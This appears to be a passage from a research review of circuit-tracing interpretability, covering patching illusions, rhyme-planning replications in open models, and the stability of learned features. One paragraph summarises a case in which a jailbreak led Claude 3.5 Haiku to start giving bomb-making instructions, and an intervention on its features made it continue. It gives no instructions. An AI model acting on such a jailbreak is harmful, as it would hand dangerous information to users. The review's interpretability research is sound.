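The worry about unnatural activations is older than circuit tracing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in subspace patching, a technique that copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another. With invented numbers, suppose the state has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, though later layers would respond if it weren't. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction from A to B:

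$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate is now 1, which switches on a dormant pathway and changes the output. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal.

This illusion is a particular danger for methods that search for whichever direction produces the desired effect. Lindsey and colleagues are less exposed, because they fixed their feature groups before measuring the results. But Grant and colleagues show that dormant pathways can also cause trouble without such a search. In their small artificial network, one unit computes

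$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

and is zero on every natural input. They took an example of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between the two classes. The result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), gives $u = 0.5$, and the network switches its answer to class A. The edit appears to have worked, but it worked through a unit that the network never uses for class A. When they moved the edited state back within the range of natural class A examples, the effect disappeared.

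Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural states in practice. A change that doesn't affect later layers is harmless, so they don't conclude that the methods are invalid. They recommend reporting how far an edit moves the model from its normal states and repeating the edit in different contexts.

Researchers have started to run such checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the shifts caused by its edits to Gemma 3 with the natural variation over 3,000 trials. Edits at one token position strongly affected the model's stated confidence. Edits at the next position shifted the internal state about as far but had markedly different effects, so general disruption can't explain the result. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes another approach, which moves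 the state along the curved surface that natural activations occupy, whereas a straight-line edit might leave that surface.

The best reply to the objection that interventions may activate dormant pathways is that the results of circuit tracing are specific. A dormant pathway might well produce a different answer, but it would be unlikely to give the right synonym in three languages by coincidence. This defence doesn't cover experiments in which a behaviour only becomes less frequent.

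### Whether the model uses the route

An edit can produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally take. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this with steering vectors, which researchers build by averaging a model's activity on a task and then add to its internal state. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between a run whose prompt demonstrated the task properly and one whose prompt didn't. Vectors the size of that difference did almost nothing, as did copying the real activation at a single layer from a successful run.

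These results don't transfer directly to circuit tracing. Shih and colleagues chose two settings where steering was especially strong, and they edited only one layer, whereas constrained patching usually covers several. If a model builds up its answer over many layers, a natural-sized edit at one of them may fail even when the direction is right. Still, a vector can steer a model reliably without recreating the state the model would normally be in.

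They also gave an example of better evidence. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then edited its internal record of the current state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for comparable random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was evidently computing with the edited value.

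Researchers could run the same test on the Dallas swap, where "California" features might push directly towards "Sacramento", just as "Texas" features push directly towards "Austin". They could inject the same "California" features into a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the model is using California as the state, it should answer "Los Angeles". The language experiments are already close to this design.

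Interventions with frozen attention also call for caution, because they can suggest the opposite of what the unrestricted model would do. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a jailbreak gets Claude 3.5 Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb, and the model then breaks off by starting a new sentence with "However". Setting the "new sentence" features to zero mostly made the model refuse without the "However" when attention patterns were fixed, but made it continue with the instructions when attention was free to respond.

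### Which claims the interventions support

From best supported to least, the claims rank roughly as follows:

1. **Certain features can control the answer.** Swaps in two models produced specific, predicted answers, and random features almost never did.
2. **The model reuses the same features in different settings.** The synonym features worked in three languages, and the addition feature worked in a citation. The evidence is strong for these prompts but doesn't show how common such reuse is.
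3. **The model takes a given step when nobody intervenes.** The "Texas" features are active on the unedited prompt, and both suppressing and replacing them have the expected effects. The large doses leave some doubt.
4. **A group of features helps cause a behaviour.** The hidden-goal results support this, but less firmly, because suppression is easy and there was no random comparison.
5. **The individual arrows in a graph are accurate.** Agreement is reasonable over a few layers and poor over many.
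6. **The path in the narrative is the main route to the answer.** Large doses can make a minor path decisive, as in the chocolate case. A better test would set the features to zero, leave attention free and measure how much of the answer's probability remains.
7. **Nothing else contributed.** Interventions can't establish this, because they test only the features that someone has found and decided to change.

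## Repeating the rhyme-planning result on open models

The best-known result of circuit tracing, that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, comes from interventions on a model that only Anthropic can run. Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some found it in every model they tried, some in only one large model, and some in none.

### The rabbit poem

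Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced back from "rabbit" led to the line break, before the second line began. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then activated "say rabbit" features just before the last word. If the model had been improvising, it would have written most of the line freely and picked a word with the right sound and topic only at the end.

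The team tested where this choice takes effect by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The team then looked at the words leading up to the rhyme. A graph for the word "like" showed the same "rabbit" features activating features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the most important result for the claim of planning, because if the model stored a possible rhyme at the line break but ignored it until the last word, suppressing it would leave the middle of the line unchanged.

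The team also let the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, 500 times per experiment, and the line's structure changed to suit the new ending. The same kind of injection produced the chosen ending 70% of the time in the 25 poems mentioned earlier.

The position test changed features for particular words, which in Haiku are active only at the line break. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the rhyme sound on "it", the last word of the first line, and that gap matters for the later studies.

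### Information present and information used

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the logic of these experiments into a definition. A model plans, in their sense, if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
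2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

The definition concerns only cause and effect, not intention. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate it with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition, but it would meet the second only if the representation also caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

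The study is not fully independent of the original work. Emmanuel Ameisen works at Anthropic and is first author on the paper that introduced circuit tracing, and Michael Hanna did the research through the Anthropic Fellows Program. But they used open models and published their code and data, so outsiders can check the results.

Much of the earlier work on planning had only looked for signs of the future word inside the model, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that those activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

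Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe can predict a word the model will write later from its activations, even when replacing those activations usually doesn't change the word. They asked several models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with a score of 0.6–0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all of the model's activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Across the models they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually didn't change. The model may have chosen the animal later, or kept the relevant information in several places.

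### Planning a word or two ahead

Both conditions are easiest to meet when the planned word comes almost immediately. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To say "accountant", a model must first write "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

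The 14B model had features for "accountant" that activated features for the right article. Setting such features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where they had succeeded, and multiplying them by five greatly improved the models' performance where they had failed. Boosting random features had no such benefit. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

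A test with "is" and "are" gave similar results. Given a prompt in which four of five dogs leave, small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" mostly failed because the models had few features for the upcoming noun.

Other researchers have found the same kind of short-range planning. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the internal state of 23 models while the models processed a question, pushing the answer, for example, from "eye" towards "heart". The article shifted from "an" towards "a" before the noun appeared.

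In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B as it wrote a program to sort pairs by their second item. A feature for the digit "1", which the program needed later to select that item, already influenced the model's prediction of an earlier comma. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other code, the same model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

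These results make it fairly safe to say that language models sometimes prepare for a word before writing it. The claim about the rabbit poem is larger, because it says the model prepares for a word most of a line ahead.

### Whether the coming rhyme shapes the line

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that promoted "habit" early and, when suppressed, changed the next word and the words in between and removed "habit" from the line. None did all of this. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised. One poem is weak evidence about the model in general, though, because a model that planned half of its couplets would fail a one-poem test half the time.

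Hanna and Ameisen used a much larger set of 985 first lines. Their 14B model rhymed correctly on about 60% of them. They then built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, the graphs showed little preparation for the rhyme at the start of the second line. Later, "near end of line" features led the models to attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound.

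To test this, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. The words in between also changed, but the second condition requires them to change in a way that suits the new rhyme. If they do, we would expect

$$P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{steered line}) > P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{original line})$$

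Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions of the line and had each model complete them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The success rates were about equal for the two versions. The larger models showed a slight difference in the expected direction, but overall the intervention changed the line without making it a better lead-in to the rhyme.

There were some exceptions over shorter distances. Before writing "in the night", the 14B model sometimes had an active "say night" feature that seemed to help produce the whole phrase. When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the model in ordinary stories, only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the preceding words to it.

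Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion, that this kind of planning is universal and present from 1B parameters upward. They worked with ten groups of rhyming words and 105 first lines for each. For each model, they averaged the activations at a chosen layer and token over lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original rhyme}})$$

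The factor of 1.5 made the effect more consistent. The researchers applied the change at a single token and chose the layer and position where it worked best, so their results are best cases. For most models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended with the correct one.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed to suit the new ending.

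To measure this in general, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model predict the missing word. This tested, for instance, whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would still produce "trick". All the models recovered words from the right rhyme group more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

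This test may be more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. It removes the first line and the steering, so any recovery of the rhyme has to come from the words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, which could have hidden small differences between the two versions. But Maar and colleagues' score could partly reflect topic. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness might well end in "light" without any planning. Steering towards a different rhyme reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the averaged activations could also encode a topic.

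The two results are compatible if the upcoming rhyme often has a modest influence on the line, but a full set-up like the one in the rabbit poem is rare in models of this size.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. This does not by itself show planning, because changing a model's internal representation of "brick" to resemble "pain" is close to changing the poem itself. Steering would also redirect a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment, since that model still has to use the first line's last word.

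An effect at the line break is more informative, because the model must first have moved information about the rhyme there. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. In Gemma 2 9B they also found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active on such a word at the end of the first line and again at the following line break, but not at the line break after the second line, when the model had no further rhyme to produce. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not activate this way at line breaks, which fits the failure of steering there.

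In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the same question by testing separately whether models contain information about the coming rhyme and whether they use it. They studied 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70B parameters. Probes could predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break, and in the largest model of each family they were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1B parameters to 0.38 at 27B.

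Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". If the copied state carries the rhyme and the model uses it, the second line should rhyme with the word from the prompt whose state was copied. The table gives the share of second lines that did so when they copied the state at all layers at one position.

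| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten models not shown, the figure for the line break was between 0% and 7%. So Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had information about the rhyme at the line break but barely used it there.

Copying one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differed. Up to about layer 30, changing the last word redirected the rhyme. After that, changing the last word had much less effect, and changing the line break redirected the rhyme instead, with a peak success rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78) at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the peak effect, whereas changing random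 sets of heads had no effect.

The main weakness of the patching experiment is its small size. It used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across pairs. But a separate steering test with many more prompts supported the same conclusion, with success rates at the line break of 0.85 to 0.95 between layers 30 and 40.

Ma and Rui also caution that inserted information might affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Maar and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same model without inserting anything. When they stopped the model attending to the line break, it could still rhyme well by using the last word. When they blocked the last word instead, it could still rhyme, evidently by using the line break. Blocking both badly damaged its rhyming. The line break is therefore a source of the rhyme in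 Gemma 3 27B, but not the only one.

### A failed replication in small models

The first work on the smallest models, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026), reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have the same planning site as Haiku. Its prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing features for that rhyme and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when done at one particular token.

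That token was the last in the prompt, immediately before the missing word. In Haiku, the effective token was the line break, several words earlier. An intervention just before the output can directly make "around" more likely, so it works whether or not the model has planned anything. Jacopin corrected the paper in July, after further experiments showed that interventions at the line break did not redirect the rhyme in these models.

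The follow-up *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested seven pairings of open models and CLTs, using four models with between 0.6B and 2.6B parameters. The effect peaked at the last token of the prompt in six pairings and one token earlier in the seventh. The injected word's probability rose enough to change what the model would write in only two pairings, where it reached 0.48 and 0.85.

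Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave little room for planning, so Jacopin also cut them off at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. The models wrote 8,640 lines, including some without any intervention. The intervention had a strong effect, but only for about one word. With one CLT for Gemma, injecting "around" made it the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, yet the ending usually stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the poem's third line.

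This failure is less obvious in a simple count of rhymes, because a line that ends by repeating the injected word counts as a rhyme. Lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of them contained the injected word. Among lines without that word, the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin devised this second count after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the planned analysis, which also found no clear effect.

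The choice of features could also explain the failure. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these CLTs and so picked features by the words they promote. Such features are good at producing a word immediately, but may not be the ones that would store it for later. The last experiment therefore used no transcoder. It copied the entire internal state at the line break from one poem into another that was identical up to the final word of the third line. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines (0.9%), compared with 4 (0.3%) without the change. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

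The copied states differed between the two poems, so some information about the third line's ending was present at the line break, but it had almost no effect on the rhyme. This test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rhymed too rarely on the prompts needed for the test.

Jacopin describes the outcome as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" and offers three readings. Planning at the line break may require a larger model. The small models may plan in a form that the CLTs can't reveal, though the test without a transcoder makes this less likely. Or they may simply improvise.

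Jacopin accepts that the experiments don't establish improvisation. Changing the line break leaves the last word of the third line intact, so the model could still attend to that word throughout the new line and prepare for the rhyme gradually. The result does rule out a large role for the line break in Gemma 2 2B on these poems.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, Ma and Rui, and Jacopin all tested Qwen3 models, and their measurements are compatible. Changing the end of the first line often changes the rhyme, at least in the larger models. The three studies that tested the line break separately found little effect there. Maar and colleagues count this behaviour as planning because the rhyme also affects the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found too little evidence that those words prepare for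 the rhyme. Ma and Rui say the models simply rely on the earlier rhyme word throughout.

Scale explains some of the remaining differences. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, larger models were better at both kinds of planning, and among the Gemma-3 models only the largest used the line break. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but it is probably larger than most of the open models in these studies, so its result would fit the trend.

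But size can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, while the larger Gemma-3-12B doesn't. (Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B used the line break, but they didn't test Gemma 2, so their finding doesn't conflict with Maar and colleagues' result.) Some difference in how the models are built or trained must also matter, but none of the studies identifies it.

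One possible cause is how models split text into tokens. In Ma and Rui's prompts, Gemma treats a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. But this doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text in the same way as the 27B version and don't use the line break. Steering at the line break also had little effect in Qwen and Llama on prompts published by Maar and colleagues that have no comma at the end of the line.

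The main findings don't depend on a single tool. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders, Jacopin mainly used CLTs, and the other two 2026 studies relied mainly on methods that need neither. Using steering, patching and attention blocking, two separate teams found that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break. A mechanism like the one in the Haiku graph therefore exists in at least one other large model, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on transcoders. The negative result in Gemma 2 2B also held with and without a CLT.

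The tools differ in what they can test. Steering by averages and patching showed that models can represent a rhyme sound at the line break, but the Haiku result concerns particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards either "light" or "night", which rhyme, on one prompt. They changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Both effects were weaker than those for whole groups of rhymes, so the researchers suggested that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

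No open-model study has yet reproduced the full rabbit result, in which features for specific words at the line break both determine the ending and lead the rest of the line towards it. Gemma 3 27B looks like the best candidate for a complete test, because researchers already know that it uses the line break. They would need good transcoders for it, and could then repeat each of Anthropic's interventions on a random sample of couplets.

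### Whether outsiders have tested Haiku

None of these studies examined Haiku itself. Maar and colleagues say outsiders can't reproduce the result because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. In September 2026, Jacopin wrote that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the experiment from end to end.

Anthropic has released tools for tracing open models and tried them on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations as examples. Other researchers can use these tools to test the method, but not Anthropic's results on Haiku.

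Even the work on open models overlaps somewhat with the original team. Besides Ameisen, the overlap includes Callum McDougall, who is now at Google DeepMind and co-wrote both the Haiku paper and Maar and colleagues' study. Ma and Rui are at Stanford, and Jacopin works at Cosmic AI, a French company.

Outsiders could still check part of the claim using only text that Haiku has written. They could collect its couplets, delete the first line and the final rhyming word, and see whether another model can recover the missing word from what remains. Frequent success would support the idea that Haiku prepares its endings. Testing whether it does so at the line break, or with features for "rabbit" and "habit", would require access to the model's internals.

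## Controls with random networks and repeated runs

The rhyme studies tested a result by looking for it in other models. Researchers can also test an analysis by running it on an untrained network, which should turn up nothing. Or they can repeat it on the same model, which should give similar results.

The best-known control using a subject with no real signal comes from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content. This kind of analysis tests each small volume of the brain separately, so some volumes pass by chance. As an invented example, if there were 50,000 volumes and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 50 would look active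 even with no brain activity. Correcting for the number of tests removes the effect.

Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that their own field has this problem and a deeper one, since several explanations may fit a network equally well, as they did in the small Boolean networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how much it varies and test it against a stated alternative, such as the same network with random weights. Suppose an explanation scores $T$ on the real network, and the same analysis scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is then

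$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 20 random networks all score below the real one, this gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

They tried the test on probes, using 100 randomised copies of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the real BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none was distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. Much of the information a probe needs is already in the words, and random layers preserve some of it. The middle layers did pass the test when the task was to identify parts of speech.

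*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues call their graphs hypotheses, so the demand for controls applies mainly to the mechanisms they claim after running interventions.

### Readable features in random transformers

The closest thing to a random-network control for circuit tracing comes from work on sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model label each feature from example texts. They then measured how well a language model could use each label to tell where the feature was active.

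The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. So a readable label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

In random networks, however, the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network could plausibly yield an early feature for the word "Dallas", but it is much less likely to yield a middle-layer feature that is active on varied text about Texas. The finding therefore casts more doubt on labels for single words than on the intermediate steps that make the narratives interesting. But Heap and colleagues didn't test transcoders or trace connections between features.

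### Training the features again

If a feature is part of how a model works, a sparse autoencoder trained from a different random seed should learn it too, but often it doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds.

The share of features that reappear from one autoencoder to another depends heavily on the settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature from one had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that about 64% of features were stable at one sparsity setting, 56% at another and close to zero at a third.

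Features that don't reappear in repeated runs seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for unstable features being active less often, but removing the unstable ones did much less damage to the model's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they also spanned much the same directions in every run, so the autoencoders may have been splitting the same space into different features.

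Transcoders trained with different random seeds also learn largely different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of per-layer transcoders, differing only in their seed, for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for 30% of all feature activity. Increasing the dictionary to a million features raised the number of matches only to 22,000, which accounted for 14% of activity. In most of the transcoders, the majority of matched features closely resembled single neurons.

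These transcoders kept a fixed number of features active. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained some with JumpReLU, the activation function used in Anthropic's CLTs. In those transcoders, a substantial number of features recurred across runs without resembling a neuron. Anthropic's dictionaries may therefore be more stable, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test CLTs in this experiment.

A graph could be reproduced across training runs even if its individual nodes are not, because one run's dictionary might use two features where another's uses three. Li tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six seeds. Matching features one to one between two runs reproduced 22% of a graph, measured by squared edge weights. Writing each feature as a combination of features from the other run reproduced 57%.

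Attribution graphs include only active features, so Li also looked at the part of the graph with active features alone. The combinations reproduced 85% of that part when they could draw on every feature in the other run, but 47% when they could draw only on the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff for being active recovered 73% of the loss.

Li's result is the most direct evidence on how an attribution graph changes with the seed, although it covers only one pair of layers in a very small model. It suggests that two teams with separately trained dictionaries could draw quite different nodes for the same computation. Li didn't test whether supernodes hide some of that difference, but they may, since a researcher would probably group all the Texas features together however the dictionary had split them.

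### Searching for the same circuit twice

Most studies of repeated runs concern the older circuit-search methods that Mahale tested, which use many prompts at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran such searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with three simple language tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges the circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

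Resampling the prompts at random, allowing repeats, gave an average overlap of 0.56, or about 14 shared edges between two circuits of 20 edges each. Rewording the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80.

Changing the settings could reduce the agreement between circuits much more. On a task about choosing a later year, one version of the method found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. They shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, failing on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure of accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The circuits also differed from each other on a task about names, but that result is less informative because every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

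Circuit searches can be much more stable than this. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a search on three samples of prompts in each of four models, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Circuits made of random edges failed at the task.

A circuit may also be stable because it contains parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks. At the level of whole attention heads and MLP layers, a typical prompt's circuit drew 88.6% of its parts from a common set for that task. But with one of their two search methods, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. The circuits also depended more on the search method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with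 0.56 for one method's circuits for different tasks.

Neuron-level circuits were specific to their tasks, but a typical prompt's circuit drew only 3.9% of its neurons from the common set. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that building circuits from features doesn't solve this problem. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), however, reports that attribution graphs aimed at a chosen concept share a stable core of features across prompts.

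The sampling results don't apply directly to the published attribution graphs. Each graph explains one prompt, so there is no set of prompts to resample, and the software computes the graph's edges exactly for the local replacement model. The results do apply when someone uses a graph's explanation for other prompts. The graphs for the multilingual prompts showed how much the important features can vary. The effect of settings is also relevant, because circuit tracing requires choosing thresholds and transcoders.

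### Small circuits that pass for the wrong reason

A circuit can be stable, readable and accurate, and still misdescribe the model. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights were zero, then used automatic pruning to find the smallest set of nodes that could still do a task. The circuits were small and easy to read. A 2026 replication got similar results, but also found that the pruning could produce circuits the model didn't use.

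One test used a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after the opening of a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the right word more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose a pronoun for the first person. Every example used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that did well on such examples. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases.

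Pruning a network can produce a circuit that passes its test but omits parts the model uses, because the effects of the removed parts may cancel out. Suppose one part raises the score of the right answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit still passes and the explanation includes neither part.

The proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, or to have an adversary choose the most damaging subset. If each of the two parts has a 50% chance of being removed, exactly one is removed half the time, and the score shifts by 5. An adversary would find that case every time. The adversary needs restrictions, such as having to choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a correct circuit.

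Attribution graphs should be less prone to this failure. Their pruning ranks nodes by the size of their influence, regardless of sign, so nodes contributing +5 and −5 would both rank highly. The selection of nodes also isn't trained to produce the right answer. This argument rests only on how the procedure works, but researchers could test it by removing random subsets of the discarded nodes from a local replacement model and checking whether the answer stays the same.

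### What interventions already rule out

Defenders of circuit tracing can reply that its main claims rest on interventions in trained models, not on readable labels. A random network does not tend to answer "Sacramento" when someone injects features for California. Birardi and Paulo found in their state swaps that random features in a trained model rarely produce the intended answer either. Random controls also supported the rhyme experiments on Gemma 3 27B.

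This rules out the simplest kind of dead salmon, in which the labelled features have nothing to do with the answer, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has found the units the model itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. They then tested whether swapping features could change one fact about a place, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

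| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Output directions kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Output directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Input directions fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. The labels for the version kept near random values were also almost as good as those for the fully trained one, scoring 0.87 against 0.90.

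"Near random" still leaves a lot of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other, learned direction at right angles to it:

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

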